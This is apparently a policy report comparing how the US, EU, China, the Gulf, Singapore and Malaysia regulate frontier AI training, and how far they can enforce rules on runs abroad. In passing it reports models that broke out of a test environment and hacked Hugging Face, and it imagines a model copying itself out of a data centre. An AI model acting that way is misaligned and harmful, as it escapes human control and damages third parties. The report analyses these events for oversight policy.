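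Reportedly, none of the four had collapsed. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citigroup and JPMorgan kept working on the Bridge loan but added a clause on US chip controls, under which a breach of export law could let them declare the borrower in default. By early December, lenders were increasingly asking for proof of a US licence before releasing money to buy chips, according to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026). Banks have thus started to check compliance with American rules in countries where BIS has few staff.

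Share prices also fell, with MN Holdings, a Malaysian company, losing as much as 19% during trading on 17 November (EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026)). DayOne paused its plan to list its shares in the United States. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that investors were already questioning the sector's financing and returns.

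Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to companies and US officials, and looking for ways to give Singaporean businesses "trusted access" to the technology (EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026)).

Malaysia has tried to satisfy the US without turning away China. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. The government was also asking American officials how the rule applied to services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). When BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist in late November over suspected diversion, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data centre operator not to host or serve them.

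On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) makes clear that he meant exports of chips produced in Malaysia. His remarks leave open whether Malaysia would help enforce limits on Chinese customers who rent computing power there.

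Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the restrictions would reduce the advanced computing available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. Lau has an interest in how governments see the restrictions, but admitting to investors that a product will be late hurts a company, which makes his statement more credible.

### Where the demand may go next

The rule applies to data centres everywhere, so large Chinese customers cannot escape it by moving to another country. Earlier restrictions closed off China but left Malaysia open. Katten, a law firm, advised lenders that the main risk comes from a data centre's customers rather than its location. Garcia Herrero reports that lenders or investors are already reviewing deals in Japan, and thinks ByteDance's data centres in Finland could be affected.

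Some of the work will probably move back to China and run on Chinese chips. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies would build new domestic computing centres in 2027 even if that meant slower progress and lower returns, because none of them dares to fall behind. Chip supply will limit how fast they can do this, because AI chip designers compete with makers of phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's main advanced chip manufacturer. Operators in Southeast Asia could also install Chinese AI chips, but Chen Jingwei thinks the chips need time to mature.

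American cloud companies can still bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, so they may take over some of the space that Chinese tenants leave, though they won't necessarily need all of it. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity operators have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Operators had reserved electricity early and set aside about half of it for Chinese clients.

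Even a quick reversal of the rule might not restore the old arrangement. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings, a credit rating agency, wrote on 24 November that operators and lenders would probably stay cautious even if the US dropped it the next day, as real-options theory would predict. Policy could also become stricter. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that members of Congress want to add further export controls to the annual defence bill.

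Where Chinese developers train will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants. A trade truce between the US and China expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before existing rentals need licences. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese developers could keep training in Johor with the US government's knowledge. If it refuses them, developers will do more of their training in China, on chips that the US has much less control over.

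## How safety rules for developers differ between host countries

Most AI safety laws apply to a developer because it offers a model in a market or because it trained a very large one, regardless of where it did the training. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Malaysia have no known law of either kind, so they require less of developers than the EU or California does, as critics say. But a company that moves a training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi escapes few legal duties, because neither Texas nor the federal government imposes many.

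### The rules in early December 2026

New York's act appears in both tables, although it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An entry of "None known" is less certain than "no", because several governments were drafting AI laws during 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duties | Assess severe risks? | Report incidents? | Publish a safety plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | Nothing; review before release is voluntary | No | No | No |
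| California | Training above 10^26 operations; the main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Yes, by the developer's own method | Within 15 days | Yes |
| New York, from 2027 | The same thresholds, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Yes, by the developer's own method | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| European Union | Placing a model on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10^25 | Yes | Without undue delay | Not in the act itself |
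| Norway and Iceland | As in the EU, once the act applies there | As in the EU | As in the EU | As in the EU |
| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in China | Yes, but mainly risks from content | Cybersecurity incidents, within hours | No |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia | None known | None known | None known for model safety | None known |

The laws differ just as much in enforcement.

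| Jurisdiction | Who may demand documents or inspect | Highest penalty | Used so far? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | Federal Trade Commission and others, under general laws | Depends on the law | Reported investigation of several developers |
| California | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI; no known penalty under the AI law |
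| New York, from 2027 | Attorney General; a new state office takes reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
| European Union | European Commission, which can also test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No known fine; power to fine dates from August 2026 |
| Norway and Iceland | Depends on how they adopt the act | As in the EU | No |
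| China | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Yes, often |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia | No AI safety regulator known | None known | No |

### The federal position in the United States

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess such models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The government cannot use this review to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished a testing framework in August, but the White House had not released it as of September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing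 AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not tell which tests companies had agreed to.

The government still has general powers it can use against developers, such as the export law behind June's order on two of Anthropic's models. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, was likely to escalate a probe into OpenAI and other developers. These powers let officials act when they notice a problem, but don't require developers to look for one.

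Texas has had an AI act since January 2026. It mainly bans people from building AI systems intended for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm, and does not require risk assessments of frontier models.

Developers' main safety duties in the United States come from state laws, which the federal government has been trying to limit. A December 2025 executive order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself; that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress that overrides, or pre-empts, state law.

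Congress has considered at least two drafts that would override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from June, which one safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft, reported in September, that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law. The Senate draft would give federal officials a power that no state has, whereas pre-emption with weak federal duties would remove most of the American rules that developers could escape by moving abroad.

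### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The definition of who is covered does not mention where the computers are.

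The main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, when it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These assessments can cover unreleased models.

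SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests and limits. A company can comply by setting itself a low standard and meeting it, though the act prohibits materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human supervision, or the model's escape from human control.

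California's list of reportable incidents is narrow, and includes theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied a frontier model from a data centre in the Gulf, the developer would not have to report it to California on that ground until someone was hurt as a result.

California's penalties are small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover would face a maximum of $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of its turnover. The EU's maximum for the same developer would be $600 million, or 3%.

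California officials have nevertheless used their powers against a frontier developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The investigation concerned an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

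The case relies on public nuisance, a legal doctrine much older than SB 53, so it is better evidence that California will act against a developer than that its new law works. It also shows that a state can challenge how a company tests its models, as well as what it sells.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further reporting rules. Large developers will fund the office and must file a statement naming their owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of at least 5%.

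New York State Senate's *S. 8828* applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so training there can bring a developer under the act even if it releases the model elsewhere. Illinois has a similar rule, quoted in DLA Piper (2026), for the disclosure statement that developers must file. These two state laws, neither of which is yet in force, are the only ones in this comparison under which the place of development clearly triggers obligations.

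Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, also call Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028. DWT (2026) argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all of them.

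Opinions differ on whether publishing plans and reports is enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of letting developers choose their own tests, but only if someone outside the company can judge the quality of those tests.

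### The European Union, Norway and Iceland

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law in the comparison. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, including Grok 4, which xAI released that July. The Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI but not the duties for general-purpose models.

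A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations, which can happen before training ends. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks that could affect the whole EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and examine a model through an interface or its source code. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. No authority in California or New York has comparable powers under the state AI laws. But the EU AI Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention entering a data centre, so enforcement even under the strongest of these laws depends on access to the model and the company.

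The act does not require developers to publish a safety plan. Companies can show how they comply by signing an official code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework and publish a summary if that would help reduce risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the act. The public may therefore learn more from a Californian filing than from a European one, although officials can find out much more in Europe.

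The EU AI Act's duties for model developers apply when a developer places its model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. An American company that trained a model in Texas and sold it in Paris would have to meet all of these duties. A company that trained in Sweden but never offered its model in Europe would probably have few, because the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

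The EU AI Act does not apply automatically in Norway and Iceland, which are in the European Economic Area (EEA) but outside the EU. A joint committee must first add the act to the EEA Agreement, and both countries must then put it into national law. Norway's government consulted on a draft law in 2025 and aimed to have it in force in 2026, with the country's communications authority coordinating supervision. It is unclear whether either country had finished these steps by December 2026.

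It is also unclear who would do the Commission's job in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that these countries follow EEA rules, usually takes the Commission's place. It has no experience of testing AI models, so the countries may prefer to leave that work to the AI Office. The delay matters little for a developer such as OpenAI or Microsoft, which would already have to follow the EU act if it sold the model in Germany.

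### China

Since August 2023, China's rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's act, they exclude research that has not reached the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. By the end of March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services.

The assessment covers 31 risks listed in a national standard. Most concern content, from subversion of state power to discrimination and commercial wrongdoing. To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Officials can also require a company to explain its training data and algorithms.

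The regulators use these powers. In June 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against abuses such as unregistered services and fake images of real people. No other authority in the tables has acted against as many products.

A model could pass the Chinese tests and still be able to help someone design a biological weapon. A voluntary Chinese government framework from September 2025 covers weapons and loss of control, but developers have no clear legal duty to test their models for these risks. So when Alibaba trains in Malaysia instead of China, it avoids few binding rules on the dangers that SB 53 covers.

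### The Gulf, Singapore and Malaysia

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have AI strategies, ethical principles and data protection laws, but neither is known to require developers to assess severe risks from their models. The UAE's 2024 AI charter describes good practice and carries no penalties. Dubai's international financial district has privacy rules for AI systems that handle personal data, but they apply only within the district.

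Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, has issued ethical principles and guidelines on generative AI. A 2025 Saudi draft law on foreign data centres could let another country's law govern some of them.

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance and testing tools. Its 2024 framework for generative AI recommends safety testing and incident reporting but requires neither. Malaysia issued voluntary guidelines the same year. Its government then began preparing an AI bill, which it hoped to finish by mid-2026, but no such act is known to be in force.

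The four hosts therefore have similar legal rules, but their prospects for stronger oversight differ. Singapore already has people who test models, and it could write binding rules fairly quickly. In Malaysia, a law on data centres could at least let the government find out who uses the chips.

### State-owned developers

In the Gulf, governments often own or run the national developers they would supervise. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, and SDAIA reports to him as prime minister. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and the council that sets the emirate's AI policy. The Technology Innovation Institute, which trained Falcon, belongs to a government research council. These leaders could stop a dangerous training run faster than EU regulators could, but an official who found a problem would have to report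 it to a leader with a strong interest in the developer's success.

A state can own a company and still leave its safety supervision to a separate agency. The Norwegian state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, for example, and the agency that supervises offshore safety publishes its orders to the company. No similar arrangement is known to exist for G42 or Humain. Foreign law might not provide this oversight. New York's act defines a "person" by listing companies and other bodies and ending with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a state-owned developer could argue that the act does not cover it. The Technology Innovation Institute would have a stronger argument than G42, because G42 also has private shareholders.

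### Staff, skills and outside scrutiny

The Commission reported in 2025 that its AI Office had about 125 staff, only some of whom work on the safety of the largest models. Reports under California's SB 53 go to an office that mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to applying the law, argues that the state needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

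The guide's list of contributors also suggests that experts are hard to keep in government. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

The US federal government has technical skill in testing AI models, despite the lack of federal legal duties on developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluates American models by agreement with their developers and published tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025. Singapore has had an AI safety institute since 2024, and in 2025 it helped lead a joint exercise with other countries on testing AI agents. Neither body can force a developer to hand over a model.

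Malaysia's National AI Office, set up in December 2024, coordinates policy and is not known to test frontier models. The UAE has a specialist AI university and its own model developers, so it has people who could test such models, but no independent body is known to employ them to do so. Rules copied from SB 53 would probably work better in Singapore than in Malaysia, and better in either than in a country where the best engineers all work for the developer.

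Journalists and employees can also uncover what a developer hides. Reporters Without Borders ranked 180 countries by press freedom in 2025:

| Country | Rank |
| --- | --- |
| Norway | 1 |
| Iceland | 17 |
| United States | 57 |
| Malaysia | 88 |
| Singapore | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 162 |
| UAE | 164 |
| China | 178 |

The UAE can imprison people for spreading false news online, which gives data centre workers good reason to keep quiet about safety problems. Its financial free zones have respected commercial courts, with foreign judges and English-style law. They could enforce a contract between Microsoft and G42, but the UAE has no safety law for them to apply.

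SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. It covers only those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. If a technician employed by G42 in Abu Dhabi saw a problem with an OpenAI training run, SB 53 would not help them, because they are not an OpenAI employee.

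EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Norwegian employment law protects permanent staff and agency workers who report wrongdoing. Malaysia's 2010 whistleblower law protects people who report to the authorities, but it is less useful when the authorities have no AI safety rules to enforce.

### What a move would change

Four possible moves would change oversight in quite different ways.

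| Developer and move | Change in legal duties | Change in outside scrutiny |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American company, Texas to Norway | Little, if it sells in the EU anyway | Stronger protection for workers at the site; freer press |
| American company, Texas to the UAE | Very little | Much weaker at the site; unchanged at headquarters |
| Chinese company, China to Malaysia | Little, if it serves the Chinese public | Freer press, but less clarity about who is using the chips |
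| G42, California to Abu Dhabi | May lose duties under SB 53, if the run is large enough | Much weaker |

Moving training from Texas to Norway probably strengthens oversight, but mostly through Norwegian institutions, because the AI Act adds few duties for a developer that already sells in Europe. Moving it from Texas to the UAE changes the legal requirements less than critics assume, since neither place requires developers to test their models. California's duties apply to the developer, so OpenAI cannot avoid them just by choosing a different data centre.

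Critics can reply that limited federal duties are a poor measure of American oversight. State attorneys general can subpoena developers, courts can order them to produce evidence, reporters can publish leaks, and employees can resign and speak publicly. California's case against OpenAI supports this reply because the state acted without waiting for Congress. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit blames the hack on the company's lack of safeguards.

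But most of these checks work through the company's offices, managers and staff, who would stay in San Francisco if the chips were in Abu Dhabi. Moving the chips would make the site itself harder to scrutinise. In Memphis in 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre from the air, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. A charity that tried this over a site near an Emirati air base would be taking a serious risk. The photographs revealed a possible source of pollution but nothing about xAI's model, Grok. For model safety, access to the developer's records and researchers matters more than a view of the building.

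The reply is much stronger for developers based in the Gulf. G42 and its partners trained Jais in California, within reach of American courts and reporters. If G42 now trained a frontier model in Abu Dhabi, the developer, the operator and most of the staff could all be there, under a government whose national security adviser chairs the company. If G42 could have trained the same model in California, training it in Abu Dhabi would be displacement to weaker oversight. If it could not have trained the model anywhere without the chips it got through the access deal, no training would have been displaced, but the deal would have added a frontier developer that no independent authority is known to supervise.

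## Enforcing safety rules when training happens abroad

A government can usually enforce its safety rules on a training run abroad if the developer has offices, staff or customers on its territory. It can demand documents, take the company to court or keep the model off its market. It can rarely enter the foreign data centre or switch off the machines without the host country's help. For US enforcement, the location of the chips therefore matters much less with OpenAI, which is based in the US, than with G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi.

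International lawyers distinguish between the power to make laws, the power to try cases and the power to enforce laws, for example by searching a building. A state may often apply its laws to events abroad, but it needs the other state's consent to enforce them there. California's SB 53 covers OpenAI wherever it trains its models, but a Californian investigator with a search warrant would have no authority in Abu Dhabi.

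### Five sources of reach

| Source of reach | What the government can do | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale in its market | Demand information, test the model, fine the seller, ban sales | The developer does not sell there |
| Developer's nationality | Order the company and its managers to hand over records or stop | The developer is foreign |
| Operator's nationality | Order the operator to keep records, check customers or cut one off | The operator is local, or the host forbids it to comply |
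| Chip supply | Refuse more chips, or attach terms to a licence | The chips are already installed |
| Territory | Enter the site, seize equipment, cut the power | Only the host country has this power |

The European Union relies mainly on companies' sales in Europe to enforce its rules. The Next Web notes that the European Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. This power works best against companies with revenue or property in Europe, because the Commission can more easily collect fines from them.

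When regulators can't reach the developer, they can still work through the operator, which knows who rents the chips and can cut off their access. The US government can pressure operators of any nationality by withholding chips, but this affects only their future purchases. If BIS refused to license any more chips for a cluster in Abu Dhabi, the cluster would keep running, though it would fall behind within a few years.

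### The study of 775 data centres

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far operators' nationality extends each government's reach. For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, about "sovereign compute projects", and searched by hand where the answer was unclear. They found 775 projects worth a total of $360 billion in 123 countries outside the United States. Some of these projects were still only planned. They recorded 26 facts about each project from news articles, industry reports and government announcements, and reviewed the entries by hand.

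The study counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. It used investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
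| Other companies in their own country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

They then estimated the US government's total reach. About 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the share over which the US government could claim authority is

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76.

The share is 80% if we use the 56% figure for AI projects. Most of it comes from data centres in the United States, and those that American companies operate abroad add 22 to 26 percentage points. They probably add less to the share of AI computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of AI computing is in the United States and 14% is in China, which leaves about 11% elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of that 11% and nothing in China, they add about six points.

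The investment shares are also uncertain. Companies from third countries ran 12% of the projects but accounted for almost none of the investment, probably because many of their projects had no published price and were counted as zero. The search question mentioned "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects with big American partners. The largest gap is the 36% of investment with no known operator. Identifying those operators could raise the American share of the total. American companies accounted for about 75% of the investment with a known operator.

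The study's list of operators includes Equinix, an American company that mostly rents space to customers who bring their own servers. Such a company can tell how much electricity a customer uses, but often not what the customer is computing. The study's data also predate much of the construction in Johor.

Every AI project in the study with identifiable chips used at least some American-designed ones. The US government can therefore influence many more foreign sites through chips than through operators, as long as those sites need new chips.

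### Four cases

The next table applies the same questions to four hypothetical training runs, each above the legal thresholds for frontier models.

| Training run | Which safety law applies? | Who can demand records? | Who can inspect the machines? | Who can stop the run? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI trains in Abu Dhabi and sells in Europe and California | SB 53 and the EU's AI Act | California, US federal agencies, European Commission | The UAE; others by agreement | OpenAI, a US court, the UAE |
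| G42 trains in Abu Dhabi for domestic use | None known | The UAE | The UAE | G42, the UAE |
| Alibaba trains in Malaysia and releases the weights | The AI Act, if it offers the model in Europe; Chinese rules, if it runs a public service in China | China and the European Commission, from Alibaba; Malaysia, from the operator | Malaysia | Alibaba, the operator, Malaysia, China |
| Mistral trains in Norway and sells in Europe | The AI Act | European Commission, from Mistral; Norway, from the operator | Norway | Mistral, a French court, Norway |

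OpenAI could run a training job in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco, where its staff would have the code, logs and test results. A subpoena to its headquarters would produce most of what a safety investigator needs. Oracle, which is to help operate Stargate UAE, is also American, so US officials could compare its records with OpenAI's. But they could only check whether either company's records matched what the machines were doing by visiting the site, which would require the UAE's permission.

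OpenAI could also stop the run remotely, so an order against the company would work nearly as well as one against the data centre. Getting the order is harder, because neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives officials an express power to halt training. A public nuisance case like the one California brought in November can end with a court ordering a company to change what it does, but rarely in time to stop a two-month run.

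If G42 trained a model for Emirati ministries, no foreign safety regulator would have a clear basis for acting. The text of SB 53 might cover G42, but a California court would need a connection between the case and California. Microsoft has rights under its contract with G42, though probably only over the systems Microsoft runs.

US export law still covers the chips. Under the Federal Register notice, G42's exemption does not override the controls on particular uses and users, so since November G42 has needed a licence to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. It would not need a licence to train its own model for its own government. Neither rule requires a safety test in either situation.

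More governments have some leverage over Alibaba's run in Malaysia. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary also needs a licence to buy the chips, so Alibaba would probably have to rent them. Since November, the operator has also needed a licence if it rents out enough of them. In the text of the rule, BIS warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or downgrading their export status. Malaysia therefore has its own reason to find out who is using the chips.

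Existing operators have 90 days to obtain a licence. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 60% of the operations in Grok 4's training run.

The AI Act would still apply to Alibaba if it gave the weights away, because supplying a model free of charge can count as placing it on the market. The act exempts openly released models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission also has practical leverage over Alibaba. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) mentions proceedings under the EU's law on online platforms against Alibaba's shopping site AliExpress and against TikTok, which ByteDance created. Companies with that much European business have more reason to respond to the Commission than a Chinese developer that only publishes weights.

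Mistral's run in Norway is the easiest to supervise, even if Norway has not yet adopted the AI Act. The Commission can question Mistral in Paris. Since 2025, Norway has required data centre operators to register with its communications authority, so Norwegian officials should at least know that the site exists and who runs it. They would have little reason to obstruct a European investigation. If Mistral rented from an American operator such as CoreWeave, US authorities could also demand records.

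### Why a rule triggered by sale comes too late

A law that applies when a company sells a model is aimed at people who might use it, but a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and a thief can steal one at any point. Developers also let unfinished models write and run code during training and testing. In July 2026, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

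Current rules impose some duties on developers before a training run is complete, although Ansari writes that the duties apply once it is complete. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists one early duty, which is to notify the Commission of a model still in development. But a company with no plans to offer the model in Europe does not have this duty, and it can change its plans later.

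Notice of a run is also a poor guide to its dangers. A run the size of Grok 4's, spread evenly over two months, would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on its second day and California's 10^26 after about twelve days. The developer can predict both dates before the run starts, but not as precisely when the model will become able to find security flaws or help design a pathogen. It may learn this only from tests late in the run or afterwards.

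The Commission's strongest remedies also concern finished models. On 11 September 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Those measures protect European customers, but a developer in Abu Dhabi that lost access to the European market could continue training.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes earlier checks. Besides giving notice of a planned run, developers would later have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get approval, as they would for a rocket launch or certain dangerous biological experiments. Independent experts would also test the model during training. None of the laws compared in the previous section requires permission to begin a run. A law that did would need a way to detect developers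 who began without it, and the location of the chips matters most for that detection.

### Models that never leave the company

A developer can keep its best model for internal use, such as writing software or doing AI research. The public cannot misuse such a model directly, but employees can misuse it, thieves can steal it, and the model can cause damage itself if it has internet access.

California's SB 53 has the clearest rule on this. It requires companies to provide regular summaries of internal risks even without a sale, but the summaries rely on the companies' own accounts.

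The AI Act is less clear about internal use. Ansari cites legal research that finds the act applies to AI systems used internally, with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply those duties in practice. The act's preamble says that a developer's own use of a model does not count as placing it on the market if the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. This exclusion might cover a model that only runs experiments, but it might not cover one that writes code for a commercial chatbot.

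If G42 or a UAE ministry used a model this way, foreign regulators might not learn that it existed. Outsiders could see a large cluster and its electricity use, but they couldn't tell from these whether the cluster was running that model or ChatGPT.

### Released weights, secrecy and emergencies

Once a developer has published a model's weights, regulators cannot recall them. They can order websites in their own countries to remove the files, but people who have already downloaded them can keep copies, run them offline and pass them on. Users can also remove safeguards with further training. If Alibaba released a dangerous model from Johor, regulators would have needed to act before the release, when only Alibaba and perhaps the Chinese government knew what the model could do.

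Host countries can also block investigators. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. The ban may not cover logs stored in Malaysia, so training outside China could make some evidence easier for foreign authorities to obtain. The UAE could treat records of a government project as state secrets. A US court might then order an American operator there to disclose the records while an Emirati official orders it to keep them secret.

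These powers are even harder to use in an emergency, because they all depend on someone outside the company knowing what has happened. Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

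SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for incidents that create an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But if a model were copying itself out of a data centre in Abu Dhabi, only the developer, the operator and the Emirati authorities could disconnect the machines within minutes, and a Californian official could do no more than call them.

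### Safety terms in export approvals

The US government could make chip exports conditional on safety tests or on notice of large training runs, but no known export approval in 2026 does so. The rules for approved foreign data centres contain a partial precedent. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the regulations, still listed terms that limited where these data centres could store the weights of certain advanced models. The terms also limited fine-tuning, or further training, to 25% of the operations used to train the original model. BIS has therefore been willing to regulate what a data centre does with a model, although it meant these rules to prevent the spread of weights. In November it removed the category of weights they covered.

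Host governments could fairly object that federal law requires no such tests in the United States, but the terms could start with what state law already requires of the largest American developers, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. The US government could ask for these terms when G42's exemption expires in April 2027.

BIS would also need people who can judge the test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the same department, has some.

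### Customer checks and reports by cloud operators

A cloud operator could verify its customers' identities and tell a regulator when one of them uses enough computing power to train a frontier model. Ansari describes earlier proposals for this, modelled on the checks banks make against money laundering. In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it does not appear to have finalized the rule.

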